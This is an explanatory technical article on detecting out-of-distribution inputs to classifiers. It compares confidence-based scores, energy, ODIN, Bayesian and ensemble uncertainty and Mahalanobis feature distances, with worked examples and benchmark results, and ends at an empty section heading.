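# Detecting inputs a classifier was not trained on: proxy signals versus models of the data

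## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a classifier's training?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning classifier receives an input unlike the data it learned from. Most classifiers assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input is a blank page or random noise. OOD detection adds a check that can hold back unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on their labels.

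Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane. The network's last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. Suppose the aeroplane produces a logit of 3 for cat and 0 for dog, perhaps because its tail fin resembles a pointed ear. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probability of cat is then 20.1 / (20.1 + 1), or about 95%, and the probability of dog is about 5%.

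The shares always add up to 100%, so nothing remains for "neither". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7 and −10 would have given the same 95%. This figure favours cat over dog on the assumption that the picture shows one or the other. For an aeroplane that assumption is false, but the output doesn't indicate this.

### What can shift

The training distribution is the source of the classifier's training inputs. For an image classifier, this is roughly every picture that the same cameras, photographers and selection rules could have produced, each with its own probability. A new input drawn from that source is in-distribution, and an input from any other source is out-of-distribution (OOD).

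Sources can differ in content or appearance. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the known classes, as with the aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but a known class still fits, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) expresses covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of images, with no change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image.

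Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred dog. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark for these methods, count it as in-distribution because a good classifier should still call it a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree for ordinary image classification but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where operators may want the system to refuse any input that departs from the training conditions. Whether a detector should flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine could therefore depend on the hospital.

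Inputs from classes missing from the training data are a more obvious problem. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a project that sorted freshwater insects into 54 classes to assess the health of streams. Accuracy on those classes was about 90%, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and nets also collect small stones, leaves and trash. According to a rough estimate in 2011, a detector with equal error rates would have rejected 20% of the insects from known classes and accepted 20% of those from novel ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier could not be used without a way to handle novel classes.

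OOD inputs are called near or far depending on how closely they resemble the training data. Among the stream samples, an insect from an unlisted species is near OOD and a leaf is far OOD. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near and the aeroplane far. Researchers usually use whole datasets as the near and far cases. When the training data are CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, as near OOD and handwritten digits as far OOD.

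The line between near and far OOD is not firm. ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000 classes so varied that Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect instead of by resemblance. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that grouping. The finding that near OOD is harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows from how the groups were defined. Authors also disagree about which group a dataset belongs to. iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, is far OOD for Zhang and colleagues but near OOD in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey that groups datasets by similarity of meaning.

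Resemblance comes in degrees, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the two groups with 64 sets of 5,000 synthetic images, graded by semantic and covariate shift. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a case called adjacent OOD, which is closer to the training data than the usual near OOD. In this case, the input shows the same face as in the training data, but with an expression that is not among the known classes.

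### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, so an OOD input can look ordinary. An outlier, by contrast, is an input that lies far from most of the others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1969 definition of samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest. If the source of the training photographs yields a hairless cat in a raincoat once in a hundred thousand pictures, that picture is an outlier but is still in-distribution.

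The opposite case is easier to overlook. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) illustrates it with single numbers in place of images. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source has the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. Nearly everything from the second source falls between −0.3 and 0.3, where training inputs are densest, so a detector that flags inputs in sparse regions will accept nearly all of it. The same detector will flag the roughly 3 in 1,000 training inputs that fall beyond −3 or 3.

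The second source is OOD under the plain definition, which covers any source other than the training distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a distribution is OOD only if nearly all of its probability, over inputs and labels together, falls where the training distribution has practically none. Aeroplanes meet this definition when the training data are cats and dogs, but the narrow normal distribution does not, provided its labels follow the same rule as before. Under the strict definition, a perfect detector is at least conceivable. When sources overlap, a value such as 0.05 could have come from either, so no method can identify its source with certainty.

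Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think the plain definition is harmful because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose dividing the term into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Researchers also use "anomaly" in different ways. Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point from a different generating process, which makes the word a synonym for an OOD input, while Li and colleagues use "anomaly detection" to mean finding points that differ greatly from the others, whatever their source.

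### Scores and error rates

A detector gives each input a numerical score. Here, a higher score means the input is more like the training data, though conventions vary. The system accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold and flags those below it.

Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3. Flagging every input that scores below 0.6 catches two of the OOD inputs but raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 removes the false alarm but catches only one OOD input. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed OOD input is compared with a false alarm.

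Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted at every possible threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the area equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. In the example, four in-distribution inputs and three OOD inputs make 12 pairs. The in-distribution input at 0.9 scores higher than all three OOD inputs, those at 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than two each, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than one. So 8 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

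The other common measure, FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate), fixes the threshold at the point where the system accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only four in-distribution inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold must drop to 0.4. The system then also accepts two of the three OOD inputs, those scoring 0.85 and 0.5, which gives an FPR@95 of 67%.

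Some papers reverse this measure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, for example, treat OOD as the "positive" class and give higher scores to stranger inputs. This does not change the AUROC, but FPR@95 becomes the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching all three OOD inputs takes a threshold above 0.85, which wrongly flags three of the four familiar inputs, or 75%. The two versions of FPR@95 measure different errors, so their values are not comparable across papers.

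Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are in practice, so both can make a detector look more useful than it is. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 20% catches eight of them but also flags about 50 ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that the AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

### Two questions a detector can ask

One family of methods computes the score by checking whether the trained classifier responds unusually to the input. These methods use a proxy signal, a quantity that stands in for the probability that the input is OOD. The signal may be the probability of the top class, or it may be computed from the logits or the features. The features are the vector of activations in an inner layer of the network, usually the last one before the logits. They are a compressed description of the picture, often several hundred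 numbers long, which training has shaped so that the classes separate.

Training does not ensure the hoped-for response to an aeroplane, which is a roughly even split between cat and dog, or features far from those of either animal. It rewarded the network for separating cats from dogs, so the features may not capture whatever distinguishes aeroplanes from both.

The second family ignores the classifier's output and tests whether the input is improbable under the training data. This requires a model of the density p(x), the probability per unit volume around the point x. Dietterich describes a simple way to build one, kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every training example and averages the bumps. The estimated density is high in crowded regions, where many bumps overlap, and close to zero in empty ones.

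Density adds to the common-sense notion of oddness by capturing unusual combinations of ordinary values, as a small example of his shows. He draws 100 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on (2, 2), in which the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, and fits a normal density to them. The point (3, −2) is only about one standard deviation from the centre in the first coordinate and two in the second, so neither value is remarkable alone. Yet the fitted density there is roughly 1,600 times lower than at the centre, because a high first coordinate hardly ever comes with a low second one. A density model can detect such combinations without any labels, but it can need a great deal of data. For kernel methods, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

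Dietterich notes that a classifier models p(y|x), whereas detecting anomalies calls for p(x) or the density of inputs within each class. Li and colleagues object to methods based on either, because neither kind tests whether the input came from a different distribution. A photograph of a cat and a dog can split the probabilities evenly and still be the kind of picture the classifier was trained on. Doubt about which known class applies, called label uncertainty, differs from doubt about whether any does. The narrow normal distribution above is a counterexample for density. The two kinds of method also overlap, since one can fit a density to the classifier's features instead of the raw input.

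### How the two approaches grew up

The earliest definitions relied on density. In the early 1990s, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* combined kernel density estimation with mixture models so that a classifier could reject faults it had never trained on, and tested the result on a NASA diagnosis task. The paper states that a learned model "must know the boundaries of its own experience". In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) studied how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, using a network that monitored oil flow through pipelines. He used the density of the training data as his criterion for novelty, which he justified by assuming that novel inputs spread evenly over a large region. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted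 a Gaussian mixture to recordings of "normal" states and detected epileptic seizures as departures from it.

Classifier-based detection became popular after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the probability of the top class as a baseline score. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the top class a probability of 91% on average, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. But real digits usually received an even higher probability, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. A badly inflated probability can still be useful because the score only has to rank real digits above noise. The method also needs no second model, and anyone with a trained classifier can apply it in a line of code.

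Refinements followed quickly. Yang and colleagues, who date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, review methods that rescale the softmax output, measure distances between features, or train the network on sample outliers. By 2023 Zhang, Yang and colleagues were comparing nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Work on density models revived in the same years, with deep generative models that could handle whole images. According to Zhang and Wischik, Nalisnick and colleagues reported a surprising result in 2019: a model fitted to CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new images from CIFAR-10.

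## Can a classifier's confidence reveal an unfamiliar input?

The classifier's own confidence is the proxy signal for an unfamiliar input that takes the least computation. Confidence scores are computed from the logits and differ in how they reduce them to a single number. Below, f_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its softmax probability.

### Scores from the probabilities

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest p_k, as a baseline. A new photograph of a dog shares many features with the training dogs, so one class should receive a much higher probability than the others. The features of an aeroplane should favour different classes, but training does not enforce this difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

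Confidence is still often lower on unfamiliar inputs. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of scenes. For one trained on handwritten digits, the AUROC against printed letters was 0.85, even though the letters received a top probability of 92% on average. The weakest result came from a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech. Its AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

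Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the same number to predict which test images the classifier would get wrong. On CIFAR-10 it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93. This makes it useful for catching errors of every kind but complicates OOD detection, because a low score may come from an unfamiliar object or from a badly lit image of a familiar one, such as a cat.

Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of just the largest. It is −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k and the sum is over all classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when the classes share it evenly. Higher entropy means a more uncertain prediction, so the detector uses negative entropy as the score.

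Entropy and the top probability always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 (with natural logarithms, as throughout), so the second input ranks as more unfamiliar by entropy. In practice the difference seems to be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a measure closely related to entropy, the divergence of the probabilities from an even split, and found that its results correlated highly with those of the top probability.

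### What softmax throws away

Both scores lose the overall level of the logits. Suppose one image produces logits of (5, 1, 0) and another produces (10, 6, 5). Every logit of the second is five higher, but the gaps between logits are the same, so the probabilities are also the same. The maximum logit and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, both keep the overall level.

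| Score | Formula | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Negative entropy | Σ p_k log p_k | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Maximum logit | max f_k | 5 | 10 |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(f_k) | 5.02 | 10.02 |

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit because the top probability can be low for familiar inputs when a classifier has many similar classes. ImageNet, for example, has 1,000 classes, including several that closely resemble one another. If a photograph raises the logits of three similar classes to 8 and leaves the rest far below, the top probability is only about one third, even though the network may have correctly identified the general kind of object. The maximum logit is still 8, so a detector that uses it does not flag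 the photograph as unfamiliar.

In their tests, the change raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.901 to 0.902. For a network trained on Places365, a collection of images of 365 types of scene, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but much of that gain came from artificial images. The AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 against computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 against photographs of scenes from 69 other classes. The look-alike argument is sound, but the photographs, which are the harder and more realistic test, give it modest support.

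The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can attach several labels to one image, such as "person" and "bicycle". These networks do not use softmax, because it can raise one label's probability only by lowering the others. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied softmax to such a network, the AUROC fell by about 20 points.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. The name comes from physics, where energy has the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score. When one logit is much larger than the others, the energy score almost equals the maximum logit, as in the table. The difference grows when many classes have similar logits, because each of them adds to the sum.

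Energy also helps explain why softmax confidence can fail to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. In the example, this is 5 − 5.02 for one image and 10 − 10.02 for the other, or about −0.02 for both. Liu and colleagues observe that both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful difference. In a real case they report, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

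Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have higher logits because each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the correct class comes to dominate the sum. However, the training loss depends only on the differences between logits, so (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) incur exactly the same loss, and a familiar image does not need high logits overall. Researchers have observed that trained networks usually give familiar images higher logits, but training does not guarantee this, even though Liu and colleagues also interpret energy as a guide to density.

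On a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score of Liu and colleagues helped much more at the strict threshold set by FPR@95 than in the overall ranking measured by AUROC. Across six OOD datasets, it cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, textures and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR@95 fell less, from 80% to 74%. These figures are for classifiers that were already trained and used without any change. Liu and colleagues obtained much lower error rates when they also fine-tuned the network on sample outliers.

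### ODIN: softening the output and nudging the input

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, an earlier method that keeps the softmax probability but makes two adjustments to what goes into it. Neither requires retraining.

The first adjustment divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The classifier learned with T = 1, and ODIN typically uses T = 1,000. Such a high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, but a detector needs only the ranking of inputs, and the temperature changes what that ranking depends on. The top probability depends mainly on the next-largest logits at T = 1, but on the average gap between the top logit and all the others at a high temperature.

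Suppose an image of a dog produces logits of 5 for dog, 1 for cat and −8 for truck, while an image of an unfamiliar object produces 5, 0.3 and 0.3. At T = 1, both have a top probability of 0.982, but the average gap between the top logit and the others is 8.5 for the dog and 4.7 for the unfamiliar object. At T = 1,000, the dog's top probability is higher, at 0.3352 compared with 0.3344. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real outputs. Their network gave a dog a fairly high logit for cat and much lower ones for car and truck, since dogs look like cats but not like vehicles. For an unfamiliar image, the logits below the top one were close together.

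Temperature scaling does not restore the information that the energy score uses. The images with logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) have identical softmax scores at any temperature, because the gaps between logits are the same for both images even after dividing by T.

The second adjustment alters the image. ODIN computes how the top probability would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises that probability. The new image is x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x)), where x is the original image, S(x) is the top probability at temperature T, and ∇ log S(x) is the list of rates of change of log S(x), one for each pixel value. The network then processes the new image, and the top probability from this second pass is the score.

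The nudge helps if it raises the score more for familiar images than for OOD images. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute rates of change. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even when the two kinds of image start with the same score, so the nudge moves their scores apart. If ε is too large, both the approximation and the detector fail.

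ODIN reduced the FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network when the OOD set was cropped images from a small version of ImageNet. Detection was harder for a CIFAR-100 network tested on resized images from the same source, where ODIN reduced the rate from 82% to 44%. It was harder still when Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as the OOD set.

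Liang and colleagues obtained these figures by choosing T and ε with 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, which most users would not have. This procedure yields a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticises it and chooses ε without OOD data. Liang and colleagues had already written that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the energy score without any tuning did about as well as ODIN, with 33% against 36% on CIFAR-10 and 74% against 75% on CIFAR-100. ODIN also needs an extra pass through the network and a gradient computation for every input, because it nudges the image.

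### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

All these scores rely on the classifier being less certain about the labels of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than about those of familiar ones. This assumption fails when a familiar input is hard to label or an unfamiliar input is easy to label. Li and colleagues tested both cases.

For the first failure, Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out ImageNet photographs that contain more than one labelled object. A picture of a desk, for example, might show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. The picture is in-distribution, but the classifier has to divide its probability among several right answers. The researchers compared these images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes do not overlap with the 1,000 the networks were trained on. The AUROC was only about 0.6 across networks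 ranging from a small ResNet-18 to a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data.

The multi-label images are a deliberately difficult subset, so a detector's AUROC on ImageNet as a whole would differ from 0.6. The result does show that treating low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity can misclassify familiar images that contain several objects. A system that sends low-confidence images to a person would send crowded scenes far more often than plain ones, whether or not anything in them was new.

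A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows the second failure. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups. The network had learned features that distinguish trucks from cars, and on those features many dogs apparently resemble trucks more than cars.

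Larger networks make the same kind of error. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has no "striped" class, confidently labelled many images from the striped category of a texture photograph collection. Every confidence score that Li and colleagues tried did little better than chance at detecting that these images were unfamiliar. This category, too, was selected because the scores fail on it.

Their broadest test, which avoids such selection, covers 14 ImageNet models and three complete OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, the textures and the iNaturalist wildlife photographs. The maximum softmax probability had a mean FPR@95 of 66.5%, compared with 95% for a score with no information. Confidence is therefore informative, but a detector using it at this threshold would miss about two thirds of the OOD images on average.

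In the same test, using logits only partly solved the problem, and the choice of formula mattered less than how similar the OOD images were to the training data. On textures, the maximum logit had a lower FPR@95 than the softmax probability for all 14 models. For a standard ResNet-50, the rate fell from 66% to 54%. On ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs are much closer to the training images, most of the models did slightly worse with the maximum logit. The rate rose from 77% to 80% for ResNet-50, but fell from 56% to 45% for the very large transformer. Averaged over all the models and datasets, each of the logit and entropy scores still accepted more than 60% of the OOD images.

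Li and colleagues repeated the test with text. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI collection to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on new examples from that collection. They then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which draws on image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The FPR@95 was between 95% and 96% on SNLI and between 83% and 88% on QNLI, depending on the score.

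On SNLI, confidence therefore detected unfamiliar inputs no better than chance. This may not be a failure, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Its captions are a covariate shift, and many users want a model to label them correctly and confidently. Under the convention of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, a detector should accept familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, which would include these captions. QNLI is better evidence for the objection because it poses a different task.

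Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the formula will fix methods based on confidence. The car-truck experiment supports even the strongest reading of this, since foreign and familiar inputs there have the same confidence. For ordinary benchmarks, the conclusion is too strong if it means that confidence is useless, as the gap between 66.5% and 95% shows. But it is right about the errors that remain after better formulas have recovered more information from the logits, because no formula can recover a distinction that the logits don't contain.

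### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Another remedy is to use several classifiers. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points usually make similar predictions on familiar images, because the training data constrained their predictions there, but may differ on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble averages the probabilities from these networks. A Bayesian neural network instead averages predictions over a probability distribution of its weights, called the posterior. This distribution starts from prior assumptions about the weights and narrows as data rule out some of their values. In practice, the average is taken over many sets of weights drawn from an approximation to the posterior.

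The advantage is that disagreement between networks is measurable separately from doubt within each network. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, known as the predictive entropy, divides into two parts:

predictive entropy = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain no matter how much data one collected. The second part estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights. This second part is called mutual information because it equals how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the label.

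If both networks in an ensemble of two see a photograph of a cat and a dog together, each might give 50% to each animal. The average prediction is then also 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.69. The individual predictions have the same entropy, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the entropy of the average and the average individual entropy, is zero. If a photograph of an aeroplane leads one network to give cat 95% and the other to give dog 95%, the average is again 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.69. But the individual entropies are only 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. A detector that uses mutual information would therefore accept the photograph of the two animals and flag the aeroplane, a distinction that cannot be made from a single network's confidence.

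The remedy works only if the networks disagree. If both have learned to associate pointed shapes with cats, both may assign the aeroplane a 95% probability of being a cat, and the mutual information is then zero.

In early tests, ensemble members did disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes testing classifiers of handwritten digits on images of letters. As the ensemble grew, the predictive entropy on letters rose while the entropy on digits stayed low. The entropy on letters rose much faster than with MC-dropout, a method that takes less computation and runs a single network several times with different units switched off at random.

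### Does the signal disappear with more data?

Li and colleagues also object in principle to using epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, the posterior would shrink to a single set of weights. No disagreement would remain, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input. Yet an aeroplane would still be OOD for a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be the same as uncertainty about whether an input is OOD.

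They illustrate this by training a single linear layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior over the layer's weights as a normal distribution around the best-fitting values. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, until its performance approached that of a single ordinary set of weights.

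Epistemic uncertainty depends on how many cats the network has seen, but whether a picture came from another source does not, so the two quantities differ. This difference does not imply that epistemic uncertainty is a poor signal when data are finite, as they always are. AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so it would stay the same if extra data halved the mutual information of every input. The signal would fail only if it shrank faster for OOD inputs than for familiar ones, or became too small to estimate.

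The Laplace experiment does not settle this point, because Li and colleagues show the top probability of the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with doubt about the label. As the posterior contracts, epistemic uncertainty affects this score less, and the score becomes ordinary softmax confidence. That would explain the decline even if mutual information alone still ranked the inputs well.

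Unlimited data also need not remove all disagreement. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel never affect a training prediction, so with independent priors, their posterior stays as wide as their prior. The networks could then disagree about an image with a bright corner, no matter how many dark-cornered images they were trained on. More generally, data from the training distribution determine how a classifier behaves on that distribution, but flexible networks that agree there can still differ elsewhere. The collapse that Li and colleagues describe is most plausible for a small set of weights on fixed features, as in their experiment.

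The Bayesian approach should help most when the training set is small. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits. They averaged over 500 sets of weights from the posterior and used other image collections as OOD data. The table gives the AUROC against Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

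| Training digits | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy, Bayesian network | Mutual information, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The Bayesian network's advantage shrank as the data grew, which fits the argument about unlimited data. But over this range, its detection improved with more data, and so did the AUROC of mutual information alone. The Bayesian network's advantage was even larger for handwritten characters from other alphabets. With 500 training digits, its predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.99, while the ordinary network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.15. That is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the ordinary network was usually more certain about foreign characters than about digits.

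Part of the Bayesian network's advantage in detection may come from its higher accuracy. Trained on 500 digits, it labelled 93% of test digits correctly, and the ordinary network labelled 84%. With 5,000 training digits, their accuracies were 98% and 97%, but a clear gap in detection remained, so accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to epistemic uncertainty. Raina and Schmah used 5,000 training images and started both networks from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. Predictive entropy was slightly better than the ordinary network's entropy on all four OOD datasets, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.96 on textures. Mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that should have identified unfamiliar inputs, was worse on all four, and on textures it was barely better than chance, at 0.56. Predictive entropy's ability to detect these inputs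 therefore came almost entirely from ordinary doubt about the label. Pre-training may have left the sampled networks too similar to disagree, though the experiment does not test that explanation. The best score on average was the maximum logit, computed after averaging the logits over the posterior.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflicting results. It shows that mutual information estimates regret, the amount by which a classifier's expected error exceeds that of the best possible classifier on the same input. The best score for OOD detection is instead a likelihood ratio, which compares the input's probability under the training distribution with its probability under the source of the anomalies. This ratio does not depend on the labels. A classifier trained to label cats and dogs may have high regret on a blurred dog because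 it handles blur badly, but its regret on an aeroplane cannot be measured because neither label is correct.

Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture. The repeated labels give an estimate of how ambiguous a picture is, and so of the regret. On a version of CIFAR-10, the methods that ranked highest for OOD detection mostly differed from those that ranked highest for identifying regret, and some pairs of methods swapped places between the top and the bottom. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds changed each ranking little, so chance does not explain the disagreement. How well a method detects OOD inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well it measures epistemic uncertainty.

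## Can the classifier's internal features reveal an unfamiliar input?

A classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of its features, so the logits can lose information that the features contain. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, and inputs with different features can have the same logits. Feature-based detectors are designed to recover the lost information by comparing the features of a new input with those of the training images.

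### Distance to the nearest class

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed scoring inputs by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the spread of the data. The method needs no retraining. It first runs the training images through the network and averages the features within each class to get a class mean μ_c. It then subtracts the class mean from each image's features and pools the differences over all classes to compute one shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together.

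For a new input with features z, the squared distance to class c is

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The detector computes this value for every class and uses the negative of the smallest as the score. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images of the same class vary little.

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The shared covariance is diag(1, 0.01), and 95% of each class lies within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99 from its mean.

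An input at (0, 1) matches the first class exactly on the first feature but is ten standard deviations away on the second. Its squared distance is 1²/0.01 = 100 from the first class and 116 from the second. The second feature adds 100 to both distances, so it cancels when the classifier compares the classes, and the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.9997. Checking distance therefore flags an input that checking confidence would accept.

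An input at (2, 0) lies halfway between the classes, so each has a probability of 0.5. It is two standard deviations from either mean, and its squared distance of 4 is within the 95% limit. A distance test would therefore accept the input, while a confidence test with any threshold above 0.5 would flag it. Neither test is always right. The input might be an object from neither class that shares features with both, but it could also be an ordinary member of one class, since about 2% of each class's inputs lie at least that far towards the other.

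Lee and colleagues chose normal distributions because, if the features of each class follow one with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not normal. When Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean, they matched the accuracy of softmax, which Salehi and colleagues take as support for the assumption that the features are normal. This result shows that the means and covariance describe the classes well enough to tell them apart, but it is weaker evidence of how rare a distance of 100 is, which is what detection depends on.

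In one of the original tests, which used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the plain distance had an FPR@95 of 45%, compared with 68% for the top softmax probability and 13% for ODIN. The rate fell to 8% when Lee and colleagues slightly altered each image to move it closer to its nearest class, much as ODIN alters images to raise confidence, and to 4% when they also combined distances from several layers. They weighted the layers by training a small classifier on validation samples. Earlier layers often detected unfamiliar scenes better than the last one, perhaps because they still held details that the network later discarded as irrelevant to its labels.

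### Subtracting what all classes share

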